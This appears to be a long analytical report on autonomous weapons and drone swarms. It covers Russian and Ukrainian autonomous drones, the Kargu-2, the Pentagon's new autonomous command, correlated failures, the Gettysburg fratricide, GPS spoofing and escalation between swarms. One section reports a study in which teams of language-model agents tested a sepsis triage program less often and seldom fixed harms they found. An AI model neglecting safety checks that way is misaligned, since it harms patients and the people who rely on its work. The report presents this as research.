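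Ukraine's military intelligence agency took apart recovered V2U drones. It found a good camera, a laser rangefinder that points at the ground, a 128-gigabyte drive that could hold pictures of the terrain, and a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer that can run image-recognition software. The agency says the drone's key feature is its "ability to autonomously search for and select targets" (Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*).

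The V2U's camera and drive are good evidence that it can navigate alone. The evidence that it chooses its own targets is weaker. Its computer could run software that does this, but the same computer could also keep a lock on a target that a person had marked. To know which the V2U does, an investigator needs its software or a reliable record of its behaviour.

Sources also disagree about whether anyone can stop a V2U. Long War Journal writes that an operator can fly it by hand over the mobile phone network, using a router and a SIM card from a Ukrainian provider. But CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* cites Ukrainian analysis of intercepted drones that lacked the communication parts an operator would need. Both could be right, because the Russians seem to have altered the design over time. A V2U with a working phone connection might have a human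 on the loop, but that is impossible without a radio. CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely fielded" a fully autonomous system, which is a fair level of confidence given this evidence.

V2Us have attacked in groups of two to about seven. In May 2025, by Beskrestnov's account, seven of them reached the village of Velykyi Burluk, formed a circle and dived at vehicles near a parcel office and at people at a nearby market. They had different colours on their wings, which Beskrestnov believes helped them recognise one another and hold formation. If so, an enemy would have no signal between the drones to jam. An operator also couldn't call them off unless the drones carried a phone link.

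Beskrestnov thinks the drones detected the vehicles and people and selected them as targets. Someone may instead have given them the location before launch or watched through their cameras. If the drones did make the selection, Long War Journal suggests that either the software couldn't tell civilian from military targets or the Russians had programmed it to treat civilian vehicles as legitimate ones, since both armies use them. Better recognition might not help here, according to Calibre Defence, because a van full of soldiers looks like any other van, whereas armoured vehicles and howitzers are easy to distinguish from anything else a drone is likely to see.

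### The gas station in Zaporizhzhia

The evidence is better for an attack on the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, in which a Russian Molniya drone killed three people near a gas station. The Molniya is a cheap drone that volunteers and civilian engineers started and the Russian state later mass-produced. Ukrainian officials told The New York Times that the drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. The drones had cameras and a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer that costs a few hundred dollars, but no antennas for communicating with an operator.

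The officials said the Jetson in the drone was not encrypted, so experts could examine its contents. They found images of the terrain and code that showed which kinds of object the drone had been trained to recognise and attack. This evidence is much stronger than that on the V2U because it includes the software as well as the parts, but the inspection was not fully independent. Times reporters saw and photographed the wreckage of two similar drones, and Nvidia confirmed that the pictures showed its module. However, Meduza points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people doesn't appear in the article.

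Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, and Meduza both call the drone fully autonomous. This is accurate for control after launch, because the drone had no antenna and nobody could steer or stop it, but only partly accurate for the choice of target. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), operators sent the drone to that particular gas station, and its software was supposed to pick out a propane tank there. Whether people or the software selected the target therefore depends on whether the gas station or the individual tank counts as the target.

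The drone failed to get around a building next to the gas station and exploded nearby without reaching a tank. On this account, the three people died because the drone steered badly, and a human pilot might have hit the same building. Humans had put them in danger by deciding to attack a gas station in a city. An operator with a live picture could have seen people close by and turned the drone away, though nothing suggests that this crew would have.

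Kateryna Bondar of CSIS calls the attack the first documented case in which a Russian drone with an autonomous system caused civilian deaths. Ukraine dates Russia's tests of such drones over Zaporizhzhia to May. A drone that looks for propane tanks near a programmed point leaves more of the choice to people than one that roams in search of vehicles, but the same hardware can do either, and someone would only have to change the list of objects and widen the search area to go from the first to the second.

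### Ten quadcopters and the Kargu-2

Ukraine may have gone further than this in 2024. Tyson (2026), in *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*, reports that Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, claimed in an interview with New Scientist that ten drones killed soldiers that year without any human oversight. According to PCWPlus' *Ukrajna már két éve tesztelte a teljesen önállóan ölő harci drónokat*, crews sent pre-programmed quadcopters close to the front, and when the drones reached the assigned area, they switched to a "Terminator mode" and attacked by themselves.

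If this happened, people chose only the area and software chose whom to kill, which would make it the clearest known case of an attack on people with a human out of the loop. The only source is Kokhanovskyy, who claims first-hand knowledge of the test, though his present company took no part in it. The drones reportedly sent back no video, so someone would have had to confirm the deaths another way, perhaps with a separate surveillance drone, and no such footage is public. In Lrytas' *Lūžio taškas karyboje* (2026), Kokhanovskyy calls the attack a test that Ukraine never put into practice.

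Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, said in July that Ukrainian forces were testing in Russian-occupied Crimea AI systems that select targets independently. Meduza knew of no reported deaths from those tests.

The oldest of these disputes is about the Kargu-2, a small attack quadcopter made by the Turkish company STM. In 2021 a United Nations panel reported that Libyan government forces had used it against supply convoys and retreating fighters, and had programmed it to attack without a data link to its operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone had hunted people by itself. STM denies this and says a human operator carries out every part of a precision strike.

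The panel's wording doesn't establish whether the Kargu-2 found its own target. A drone can attack without a data link either because it found the target itself or because an operator marked the target before the link went down, as pilots in Ukraine now do every day. Flight records or the drone's settings could show which happened, but neither is public. STM's denial describes how the company intends people to use the Kargu-2, which is weak evidence of how a militia in Libya used it.

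### Swarms in Israel and China

In May 2021, Israel used what press reports called an AI-guided swarm of drones to look for militants in Gaza. The reports describe the search much more clearly than the attacks. Drones can divide up an area and look for rocket crews while officers decide on every strike, but no public record shows whether Israeli officers did so.

The public evidence on China consists mostly of demonstrations and accusations. In 2019 the US defence secretary accused Chinese manufacturers of selling drones advertised as able to carry out lethal strikes with full autonomy. Even if true, this shows only how the manufacturers marketed them. In 2020 a state-owned company showed a truck that launches small attack drones from 48 tubes. Chinese state television reported in January 2026 that one soldier could control more than 200 drones.

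The last figure is about twice what commanders handled in DARPA's OFFSET trials, so it isn't absurd. But the claim came without published measurements like OFFSET's, and "control" could mean anything from choosing each target to pressing a launch button. There is no public evidence that China has used such a swarm in combat.

### From Replicator to a new US command

The United States has disclosed much more about its plans for drones than about who will approve their attacks. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defence, launched Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous vehicles within two years to keep pace with China. *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) found little dispute among scientists, industry experts and officials that the country would have fully autonomous lethal weapons within a few years.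 A Pentagon spokeswoman would not tell Bajak whether the department was formally assessing any such weapon.

Replicator reportedly delivered hundreds of systems by its August 2025 deadline, not thousands. The Pentagon has since turned to controlling them in groups. In January 2026 it opened a $100 million prize competition for software that turns a commander's spoken orders into instructions for a swarm. Such software would let one person direct more drones, but it doesn't determine what that person has to approve. The commander could name a specific target ("destroy that truck") or only an area ("search that valley").

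On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it will have "service-like authorities" to help the armed forces adopt drones and robots faster. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) adds that each military service will set up its own component.

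The Autonomous Warfare Command doesn't exist yet. A team called Project Agincourt is preparing it under a memo of 30 November, reported by Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The team was to send guidance to the forces by 4 December and is to consult Congress on the command's powers by 31 December. The Pentagon plans to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and to have a first working version of the command by 1 October 2027. A new command of this kind needs legislation, but if Congress doesn't act, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo.

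The command's mission, according to the memo, is to build and sustain large numbers of affordable unmanned systems and adapt them quickly. This work consists of buying, training and organising, and the command's name is not evidence of a decision to take humans out of the loop. But the command will put many more networked weapons in the hands of the same number of people, or fewer.

In August, Just Security found no public report that the United States had used an offensive weapon with no human in the loop in the recent wave of AI drones, but also no direct Pentagon statement that it doesn't deploy such weapons. Just Security says a natural reading of Directive 3000.09 is that the military does not currently authorise them. That reading may be too reassuring, because the directive lets senior officials approve such a weapon after a review, and a classified approval would not be visible to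 the public. Some projects in development could also operate with no human in the loop, including Whiplash, an effort to build autonomous armed jet skis.

The table sets out the human role in each system that has a public record detailed enough to compare.

| System | Who selects the target? | Who approves the attack? | Can anyone stop it? | Do the weapons coordinate? | Who says so? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
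| Swarmer, usual group of three | Operator, from video | Operator | Yes, with up to a minute's delay | Yes | Maker and a Ukrainian officer |
| Swarmer, "kill box" task | Software, within a set area and type | A person, for the area and type only | Doubtful | Yes | Maker |
| Spiderweb drones | Operator | Operator | Probably, while the link lasts | No public sign of it | Ukrainian government and outside analysts |
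| V2U | Software, reportedly | Nobody after launch, reportedly | Disputed | Reportedly, by wing colour | Ukrainian intelligence and a Ukrainian expert |
| Molniya in Zaporizhzhia | People chose the site, software the object | People, before launch | No | Flew as a group, coordination not shown | Ukrainian investigators; reporters saw similar wreckage |
| Ukrainian test in 2024 | Software, within a set area | People, for the area only | No | Unknown | One drone maker |
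| Kargu-2 in Libya | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | No public sign of it | UN panel; the maker denies autonomy |

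## How errors spread when no one approves each shot

The Molniya drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia had no antenna, so nobody could have stopped it after launch, but it could explode only once. A network of weapons can make many mistakes from a single cause, because the weapons share software, data and often the same view of the battlefield. If nobody approves each attack, the mistakes continue until someone notices and stops the weapons, or until the weapons run out.

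### How much harm a weapon does before someone stops it

Scharre (2016) argues in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* that the danger of an autonomous weapon depends not just on how often it attacks the wrong thing, which is the usual concern in arguments about safety, but also on how much harm it can do before a person corrects it. That harm depends on the size of its warhead, the number of shots it carries, how far it can travel, and the time between the first failure and the correction.

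The same software error can do very different amounts of harm in different weapons. Scharre compares four that could use the same radar-hunting software. The HARM, an American missile, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that its crew has chosen. If the software confuses a civilian radar with a military one, the missile can only hit something that comes into view in that time, and the crew can decide not to fire another. The Harpy searches a wide area for more than two and a half hours, and its crew may be unable to recall the ones already in the air, though each can make only one wrong attack. A reusable autonomous drone with several missiles could repeat the error until it had none left. If the same drone had to ask a person before each shot, the person could refuse after the first bad one.

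People who approve shots also make mistakes, as the Patriot shootdowns showed, and Scharre accepts this. He argues that they are useful because each approval creates a pause in which someone can notice that the last attack went wrong.

A simple formula expresses the idea:

*wrong attacks before a halt = attack rate × share of attacks that are wrong × time to notice, decide and stop*

Suppose a military launches 50 one-way drones, which attack at a steady rate of five a minute for ten minutes. If 5% of attacks are wrong and nobody intervenes, the drones make 2.5 wrong attacks on average. Now suppose a faulty software update makes them mistake tractors for rocket launchers, and the share of wrong attacks rises to 60%. The drones then make 30 wrong attacks in the same ten minutes. A supervisor who halted them after two minutes would limit the number to six.

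Noticing the error may take up most of that time, because a mistaken attack can look like a correct one until someone examines the wreck. If the drones send back no video, all 50 may be gone before anyone suspects a fault.

### Fifty mistakes with one cause

The 2.5 wrong attacks are an average. If each drone errs independently of the others, ten or more wrong attacks would happen in about one mission in 6,300, and 30 would almost never happen. If the faulty update instead affects one mission in a hundred, the average rises only to about 2.8, but that one mission ends with about 30 wrong attacks. A military that tested its drones one at a time, in all conditions, would see the error share rise from 5% to about 5.6%, which it could easily attribute to chance.

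Scharre sees human variety as a protection against widespread error, because thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same mistake at the same time. That holds for errors of judgment, but less well when everyone works from the same bad information, such as the outdated target data reported in the Minab school strike.

Engineers call it a common-mode failure when a fault strikes many machines at once because they share software, data or sensors. In one example, the computers of eight American F-22 fighters all shut down when the aircraft crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. Scharre uses the incident to show that software can interact with its environment in ways that testing has not revealed. The aircraft did not need to exchange data to fail together. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) states that correlated failure needs a common cause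 but not a communication channel. Cutting the links between drones would therefore not prevent it.

Using different software in different drones limits the spread of errors less than one might expect. In a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, programs written independently by people failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a repeat of the experiment with AI programmers. Five coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages, wrote 48 versions of the same program, which still showed substantial common-mode failure. The paper also cites evidence that different AI models make more similar errors as they become more capable. A military that buys drones from three companies may therefore get less variety than it expects, especially if all three trained their software on the same pictures.

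### One report counted three times

Sharing data can also spread one machine's error. Suppose a drone films a farm truck carrying pipes, labels it a rocket launcher, and sends the label and position to the group. Two other drones have a poor view of the truck, so their software adopts the label and each reports a launcher there. A program that combines the reports counts three sightings, and a fourth drone attacks the truck.

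Counting a repeated label as new evidence is dangerous because it can make a program too confident about a target. Suppose one vehicle in ten on a road is a launcher, and each drone's software labels 90% of launchers and 10% of other vehicles as launchers. If one drone labels a truck a launcher, there is a 50% chance that it is one. If two more drones independently gave the same label, the chance would rise to almost 99%. But if they only repeated the first drone's label, the chance would still be 50%, while the program would calculate almost 99%. A rule that requires 95% certainty would then allow an attack on a truck that has a 50% chance of not being a launcher.

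*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this kind of chain a cascading reliability failure, in which one AI agent accepts another's error as valid input. Agents built on the same model are also worse at correcting each other, because they share blind spots. People can make the same mistake, as Ramos's platoon may have done when snipers and gunners possibly reported the same figures.

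Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) measured how facts degrade as they pass through AI systems in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. They had GPT-3.5, a long-outdated language model, rewrite 100 news articles eight times in different styles. After each rewrite, the model used the new text to answer ten factual questions about the original article. Its share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60%.

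When one drone sends another a short coded label, the label is more likely to arrive without the doubt attached to it than to be altered on the way. The first drone's software may have rated a truck as only slightly more likely than not to be a launcher, but if the drone sends only the label "launcher", the others can't take that uncertainty into account.

### Rules that are sound one at a time

A network can cause harm even when none of its drones makes an error. Suppose each drone may attack a vehicle only if the strike is likely to harm no more than one bystander. Ten drones find ten military vehicles parked around a market square, and each calculates that its own strike is within the limit. Together, the strikes may harm ten bystanders, which the commander might never have accepted. Testing the drones individually would not reveal this problem, because each one followed its rule.

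An unarmed version of this problem appears in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (2026), which tests ways to monitor a surveillance swarm. Each machine stayed within its own data transmission limit, but the total exceeded the mission's limit. When jamming cut off one machine, its share dropped out of the total, and the rest of the swarm appeared to comply. A monitor that treated missing data as unknown rather than zero did not give this false all-clear. The supervisor of an armed swarm could likewise see an acceptable total of eight strikes because two other drones had lost contact and their strikes were not counted.

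### The USS *Gettysburg*

Fratricide, a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces, can happen when members of a network have different information about who is where. On 22 December 2024, the US cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 fighter that was approaching the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* to land in the Red Sea. Both crew members ejected and survived. About a minute later, the crew of a second F/A-18 saw another missile turn towards them, and it passed one or two plane lengths behind their jet. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes what Navy investigators found.

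The Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, had just attacked the ships with drones and cruise missiles. The *Gettysburg* had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and a radar aircraft overhead had a fault. The ship's equipment for recognising friendly aircraft was not working, but the crew on duty did not know. Link 16, the network that American ships and aircraft use to share positions, had also failed repeatedly in the preceding days and hours. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025), the crew was changing shifts and the jets appeared on its screens as "unknown". The crew mistook them for cruise missiles, and ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire.

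Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that key systems had been failing for weeks and that the strike group had done almost nothing about the friend-or-foe equipment. The official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), puts more weight on people. It blames too little joint training, poor cohesion across the strike group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser *Gettysburg*, which roughly means that crew members did not challenge mistakes firmly enough. The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group. The investigators held the captain responsible for a decision that was "neither responsible nor prudent", but also found that action at several levels could have prevented it.

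People were in the loop throughout, so human approval does not guarantee that a networked force will recognise its own aircraft. Nor did it stop the error quickly, as the ship fired again about a minute after the first missile.

It is harder to say whether an autonomous ship would have done better. With the same faulty inputs, it would have had the same "unknown" contacts and nobody aboard to remember that friendly jets were due back. But a program could have compared the contacts with the flight schedule, and might have detected the fault in the friend-or-foe equipment that the crew on duty missed.

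The Navy later found the same friend-or-foe software problem across its surface fleet and, according to TWZ, spent more than $55 million to correct this and other faults in its ships' combat systems. Not all of the other ships with the fault shot at friendly jets. This fits Scharre's argument that separate crews limit how far an error spreads, although many of those crews may never have faced a similar situation.

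### False signals and captured machines

An enemy can also cause errors deliberately by giving false information to one member of a network. That member passes it on, its neighbours react, and the harm may occur somewhere else.

In *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms*, Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman (2026) simulated swarms of unarmed drones. When one drone had false position data, others adjusted to it and could crash, even though nobody had tampered with them. The researchers wrote search tools to help designers find such weaknesses before a flight. The first tool found a weakness in about 49% of attempts against one popular control method, but none against another. An improved tool succeeded in about 60% and 87% of attempts, respectively. Both tools succeeded more often in larger swarms. The simulations assumed a well-informed attacker, so the percentages measure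 how common the weaknesses are, not how often an enemy would manage to exploit them.

Separate position references can expose false signals, but they are much less reliable when they can fail together. In simulations for *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026), such references caught every attack when they failed independently. Detection fell to 17% when they had a 10% rate of failing together.

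If an enemy captures a drone or takes over its software, the other drones may keep trusting its messages, and a false report of a target could draw an attack. Hammond and colleagues describe a simulation in which one manipulated image spread among up to a million AI agents. The number of steps grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. If the number of affected agents doubles at each step, it reaches a million in about 20 steps. But those agents exchanged pictures and ordinary language. Weapons that accept only short messages in a fixed format give an attacker far fewer ways to manipulate them.

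A soldier who hears a radio order to attack friendly troops will probably suspect a trick. Scharre points out that a machine lacks this common sense, so it may carry out any order that passes its security checks.

### A stop order that does not arrive

In the earlier example, the supervisor limits the faulty drones to six wrong attacks by halting them after two minutes, when 40 drones are still in the air. If jamming keeps the order from reaching eight of them, those eight will make about five more wrong attacks. If the operator can transmit only once a minute, like the operators of Swarmer's drone groups, the order is delayed by an average of 30 seconds, which adds 1.5 wrong attacks.

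Scharre distinguishes three ways to design an uncrewed weapon for when it loses contact with its supervisor. A fail-safe weapon attacks only targets that a person has already approved. A fail-dangerous weapon may also use limited force to defend itself, and a fail-deadly weapon may choose and attack new targets. The enemy has a strong reason to jam fail-safe weapons, because jamming protects any target that nobody has approved yet. If the enemy jams fail-deadly weapons, the supervisor can no longer stop the weapons, which keep choosing targets.

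When Scharre wrote, the crews of the supervised weapons that navies and armies used sat on the same ship, base or vehicle as the weapon, with a wired connection, and could disable it by hand. A crew 20 km from its drones depends on radio and software instead, and the fault that causes the wrong attacks may also block the command to stop.

Even a working connection doesn't help an operator who misunderstands what the machine is doing. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) lists alerts that come too late and confusion about the active control mode among the reasons people fail to contain an error. According to Scharre, the operator in one of the Patriot shootdowns set the battery to "ready" without realising that this would make it fire in its current mode.

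### Whether accidents are inevitable

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. These systems are complex, meaning their parts can interact in ways nobody foresaw. They are also tightly coupled, meaning one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. Perrow called these accidents "normal accidents" because, although rare, they come from the nature of the system.

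Scharre retells Perrow's main example, the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A leaking seal let moisture into an unrelated system, which shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid its indicator light. A second valve then opened to release pressure and stuck open, and its indicator light failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the stuck one. No single fault was serious, and each would have been easy to prevent.

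A network of weapons is complex in Perrow's sense, and coordination couples it more tightly because its members react to one another within seconds. An enemy is also looking for combinations of faults that the designers missed. Having a human approve each shot loosens the coupling but slows the network down.

Even a very reliable weapon will make mistakes if it has enough chances. Two of the Patriot's 11 engagements in the 2003 invasion of Iraq hit friendly aircraft, but coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, and a Pentagon panel put the number of possible encounters between Patriots and friendly aircraft in the millions. With an error chance of one in 10,000, a million encounters would produce 100 attacks on friendly aircraft.

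Researchers who study "high-reliability organisations" are more optimistic. They find that some organisations run dangerous, complex systems with very few accidents, because they train people thoroughly, expect failure and learn from near misses. The US Navy lost 16 submarines to non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963. It then introduced a strict safety programme called SUBSAFE, and in the four decades to 2003 it lost one more, which SUBSAFE had not certified. Scharre doubts that militaries could apply such standards to all autonomous weapons, and notes that Soviet and Russian submarines had a far higher accident rate. The *Gettysburg*'s neglected faults suggest that the US Navy does not apply such standards everywhere.

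Perrow's claim is hard to refute, because any system with some risk of failure will fail if people use it for long enough. A commander needs to know whether to expect an accident every month or every century, and the submarine record shows that an organisation can greatly change that rate. But submarine crews can practise most of their work in peacetime. Swarm operators face an enemy's real jamming and deception mainly in war, and the swarm's software may change between missions, so they have fewer chances to learn from near misses.

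### What teams of AI agents can show

Weapon swarms have no long accident record, and *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) describes them as not yet fully mature. Researchers have better experimental evidence about teams of AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks on a computer.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same jobs to a single agent and to a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. In one job, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was required to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both requirements, so the agents had to decide how much safety to give up.

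With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and at most about 5 for the remaining two. On another task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points. How a model behaved alone, or in a team on one task, was therefore a poor guide to how it would behave in a team on another task.

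Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. Agents in teams tested the finished sepsis program less often and were less likely to try to fix it when they found that it harmed patients. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis job, though the link was much weaker for the recommender. Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help, but a safety lead with authority over the whole project, combined with a written safety specification, usually did.

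These agents resemble today's weapons only loosely. The agents did office work, and all five models came from one company, Anthropic. The software in a V2U drone recognises shapes but doesn't reason about whose job it is to fix a problem. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) warn in *Stop Saying "AI"* that criticism of one type of military AI does not always apply to another.

Still, human designers can build the same gap into a weapons network. The team writing the recognition software may assume that the program assigning targets checks for civilians nearby, while the team writing that program assumes the recognition software does. The comparison will also be closer if militaries use language models to plan attacks or direct swarms, as the Pentagon's prize competition for spoken orders suggests they might.

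### Whether machines could still err less than soldiers

A network that fails in all these ways could still make fewer mistakes than soldiers. Soldiers get tired, frightened and angry, and some kill civilians on purpose. A drone doesn't have to shoot first to protect itself. Machines can also follow many objects at once. C-RAM, an American system that shoots down rockets and mortar shells, automatically marks off the airspace around friendly aircraft so that it won't fire there, and Scharre thinks it tracks those aircraft more precisely than people could. Shared software makes common-mode failure possible, but it also lets engineers correct an error in every copy once they have found it, while soldiers have to learn one by one.

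The argument holds even if shared faults happen. Suppose each mission involves 50 attacks and soldiers get five of them wrong. Machines usually get one wrong, but in one mission in a hundred a shared fault causes 30 wrong attacks. The machines then average about 1.3 wrong attacks per mission. The fault would have to occur in about one mission in seven for the machines' average to match the soldiers'.

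Thirty wrong attacks in ten minutes may be worse than 30 spread over several years. They could lose the military a battle if they hit its own troops, or widen a war if they hit another country's forces. This is a good reason to look at the worst missions as well as the average, but it doesn't show that such missions would be common.

To settle the matter, a military would need to compare the error rates of machines and soldiers on similar targets in similar places. It would also need to investigate every strike by either and count the enemy targets each wrongly spared. To estimate the risk of shared faults, it would have to test whole swarms under jamming and false signals, and measure how long operators take to notice a fault and stop every weapon.

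Such tests would take a long time. To be 95% confident that a shared fault occurs in fewer than one mission in a hundred, a military would need about 300 missions in a row without such a fault. A trial with 50 drones counts as one mission, not 50, because a shared fault could affect them all. A major software update could mean starting the count again, and an enemy that searches for faults will find some that trials missed. Most of the published figures for drones in Ukraine are hit rates, which aren't enough to settle the comparison.

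## How two autonomous forces can escalate against each other

A military can run such trials on its own network but not against an opponent's, because the opponent keeps its software and its rules for opening fire secret and may change both between missions. When two autonomous forces meet, the outcome depends on how each side's rules respond to the other's, and nobody has tested that combination. EFF (2018), an American digital-rights group, called this the greatest risk of military AI because the interactions between deployed systems would be "impossible to model".

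Suppose Blue's drones respond to each loss by destroying one enemy drone, and Red's respond by destroying two. When Blue exercises against a copy of its own force, losses rise steadily and a commander has time to step in. If Blue and Red fight each other, the successive losses are 1, 2, 2, 4, 4, 8, doubling every time Red replies. Blue's exercises would not have shown this. Red's exercises would have shown a steep escalation, but Red may accept that because it wants a reputation for hitting back hard.

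Two restrained forces can also escalate through miscounting. If both sides reply one for one, but each side's sensors overcount attacks by 20%, the tenth reply is about six times the size of the first attack.

Blue can partly model the interaction by simulating hundreds of invented opponents and finding which of its own rules are dangerous against many of them. But it can't be sure that any of these opponents matches the real Red.

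### Two patrols over a strait

Suppose Blue and Red each patrol a disputed strait with 20 drones, each carrying two small missiles. Both forces may fire only in self-defence. A supervisor on each side can stop the swarm, but nobody approves individual shots. Blue's software classifies a drone as an attacker if it flies straight at a Blue drone and comes within 300 metres.

The two groups are passing 600 metres apart when a Red drone swerves to avoid hitting its neighbour. The swerve points it at a Blue drone, and the two drones close at 60 metres a second. After that, each side follows its reply rule from the earlier example. Each reply takes four seconds, and we assume for simplicity that every missile hits.

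| Seconds after the swerve | What happens | Red drones lost so far | Blue drones lost so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | The Red drone crosses the 300-metre line and Blue fires | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | Blue's missile destroys it | 1 | 0 |
| 11 | Red destroys two | 1 | 2 |
| 15 | Blue destroys two | 3 | 2 |
| 19 | Red destroys four | 3 | 6 |
| 23 | Blue destroys four | 7 | 6 |
| 27 | Red destroys eight | 7 | 14 |
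| 31 | Blue destroys eight | 15 | 14 |
| 35 | Red destroys the last six | 15 | 20 |

Red's supervisor learns of the fight at about ten seconds, when the screen shows a missing drone. If the supervisor needs 20 seconds to work out what is happening, a stop order goes out at 30 seconds. By then the two sides have lost 21 drones, and eight more missiles are in the air. The two sides would have lost six drones by that point if Red had also replied one for one, and only one if Red's drones had withdrawn after their first loss.

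Either supervisor could end this fight by holding fire, because both forces fire only in reply to losses. But that supervisor would have to take one more volley without firing back, and would not know that the other side's drones would then stop.

The two sides' records would make the dispute afterwards worse. Blue's would show a Red drone on an attack run, while Red's would show Blue shooting at a drone that was avoiding a collision, so both supervisors could honestly report that the other side had started the fighting.

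Nobody has died at this point, but the next reply could kill people if the rules covered more than drones, for instance if they let a Red shore battery fire at the ship that controls Blue's swarm.

Breaking Defense reports that Tom Shugart, a retired US submarine commander who convened a wargame on the problem, thinks the rules human crews follow in close encounters fit uncrewed craft badly. Some agreements require precautions an uncrewed vessel can't take, such as keeping lookouts on duty around the clock, and others cover only crewed craft. Two swarms might therefore meet without a shared understanding of what counts as a threatening approach. CNAS (2024), the Washington think tank where Shugart worked on this, proposed confidence-building measures for uncrewed systems mainly to keep such incidents from worsening tensions between the United States and China.

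### The flash crash of 2010

Writers on autonomous weapons often compare this kind of spiral to a stock market crash. According to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*, the Dow Jones index of large American companies fell nearly 1,000 points in minutes on 6 May 2010 and then recovered. US regulators concluded that one trader triggered the crash by selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that the trader used an algorithm that sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

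High-frequency trading programs bought contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the trading volume and made the algorithm sell faster. If this trading raises the volume in a minute from 100,000 contracts to 200,000, the algorithm sells 18,000 in the next minute instead of 9,000, although no new buyers have arrived. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, which draws the parallel with military AI, adds that technical glitches made the crash worse and that its definitive cause is still uncertain.

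Scharre warned of a "flash war" in Foreign Policy (2018). In both a flash war and a flash crash, programs with secret rules react to one another, and each reaction can be reasonable by its own rule. Red's software responds to losses much as the selling algorithm in the crash responded to volume, without checking whether the response still makes sense.

But a trading program acts in thousandths of a second and can buy and sell the same contract repeatedly, while a missile takes seconds or minutes to arrive and can be used only once. The fight over the strait ended because Blue ran out of drones. It could spread from there to a whole region within minutes only if missiles and aircraft across that region were already armed, in range and under the same kind of automatic rules.

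The military case is worse in other ways. An exchange has authority over everyone who trades on it. In 2010 an automatic five-second pause in E-mini trading helped stop the fall, and the exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices. No one can pause two hostile forces at the same moment, and the sinking of a ship cannot be reversed.

### War games with human players

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Wong, Yurchak and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation that works for the US military, reports on a wargame involving AI and autonomous systems. Players put their forces on different autonomy settings to signal how determined they were. The speed of the autonomous systems then led to escalation the players had not intended.

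RAND also concluded that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals between humans, especially signals of de-escalation. A pilot who turns away after a warning shot may be signaling a wish to avoid a fight. If a Red drone had turned away over the strait, Blue's replies would not have changed, because Blue's rule counts only losses.

The study was exploratory. One wargame can show that unintended escalation is plausible, but not how often it would happen between real forces.

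An experiment with a stricter design found less cause for alarm. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis simulations from early 2023, run as a randomised controlled trial, in which players were unsure how far a rival great power had adopted AI. The rival's level of AI had no observable effect on the players' strategy, and they kept trying to combine military moves with diplomacy and economic pressure. This is evidence against the idea that a rival's AI makes leaders panic, but the experiment didn't test the danger in the strait, where the weapons respond to each other before any leader has chosen a strategy.

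### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have also run simulated crises in which large language models advised leaders or played them. The models did not control weapons, and they have little in common with the drone software that classes an approaching object as hostile. The results are relevant to the advice a government might get in the hours after a clash, if its staff use such models, but have little bearing on the first 35 seconds.

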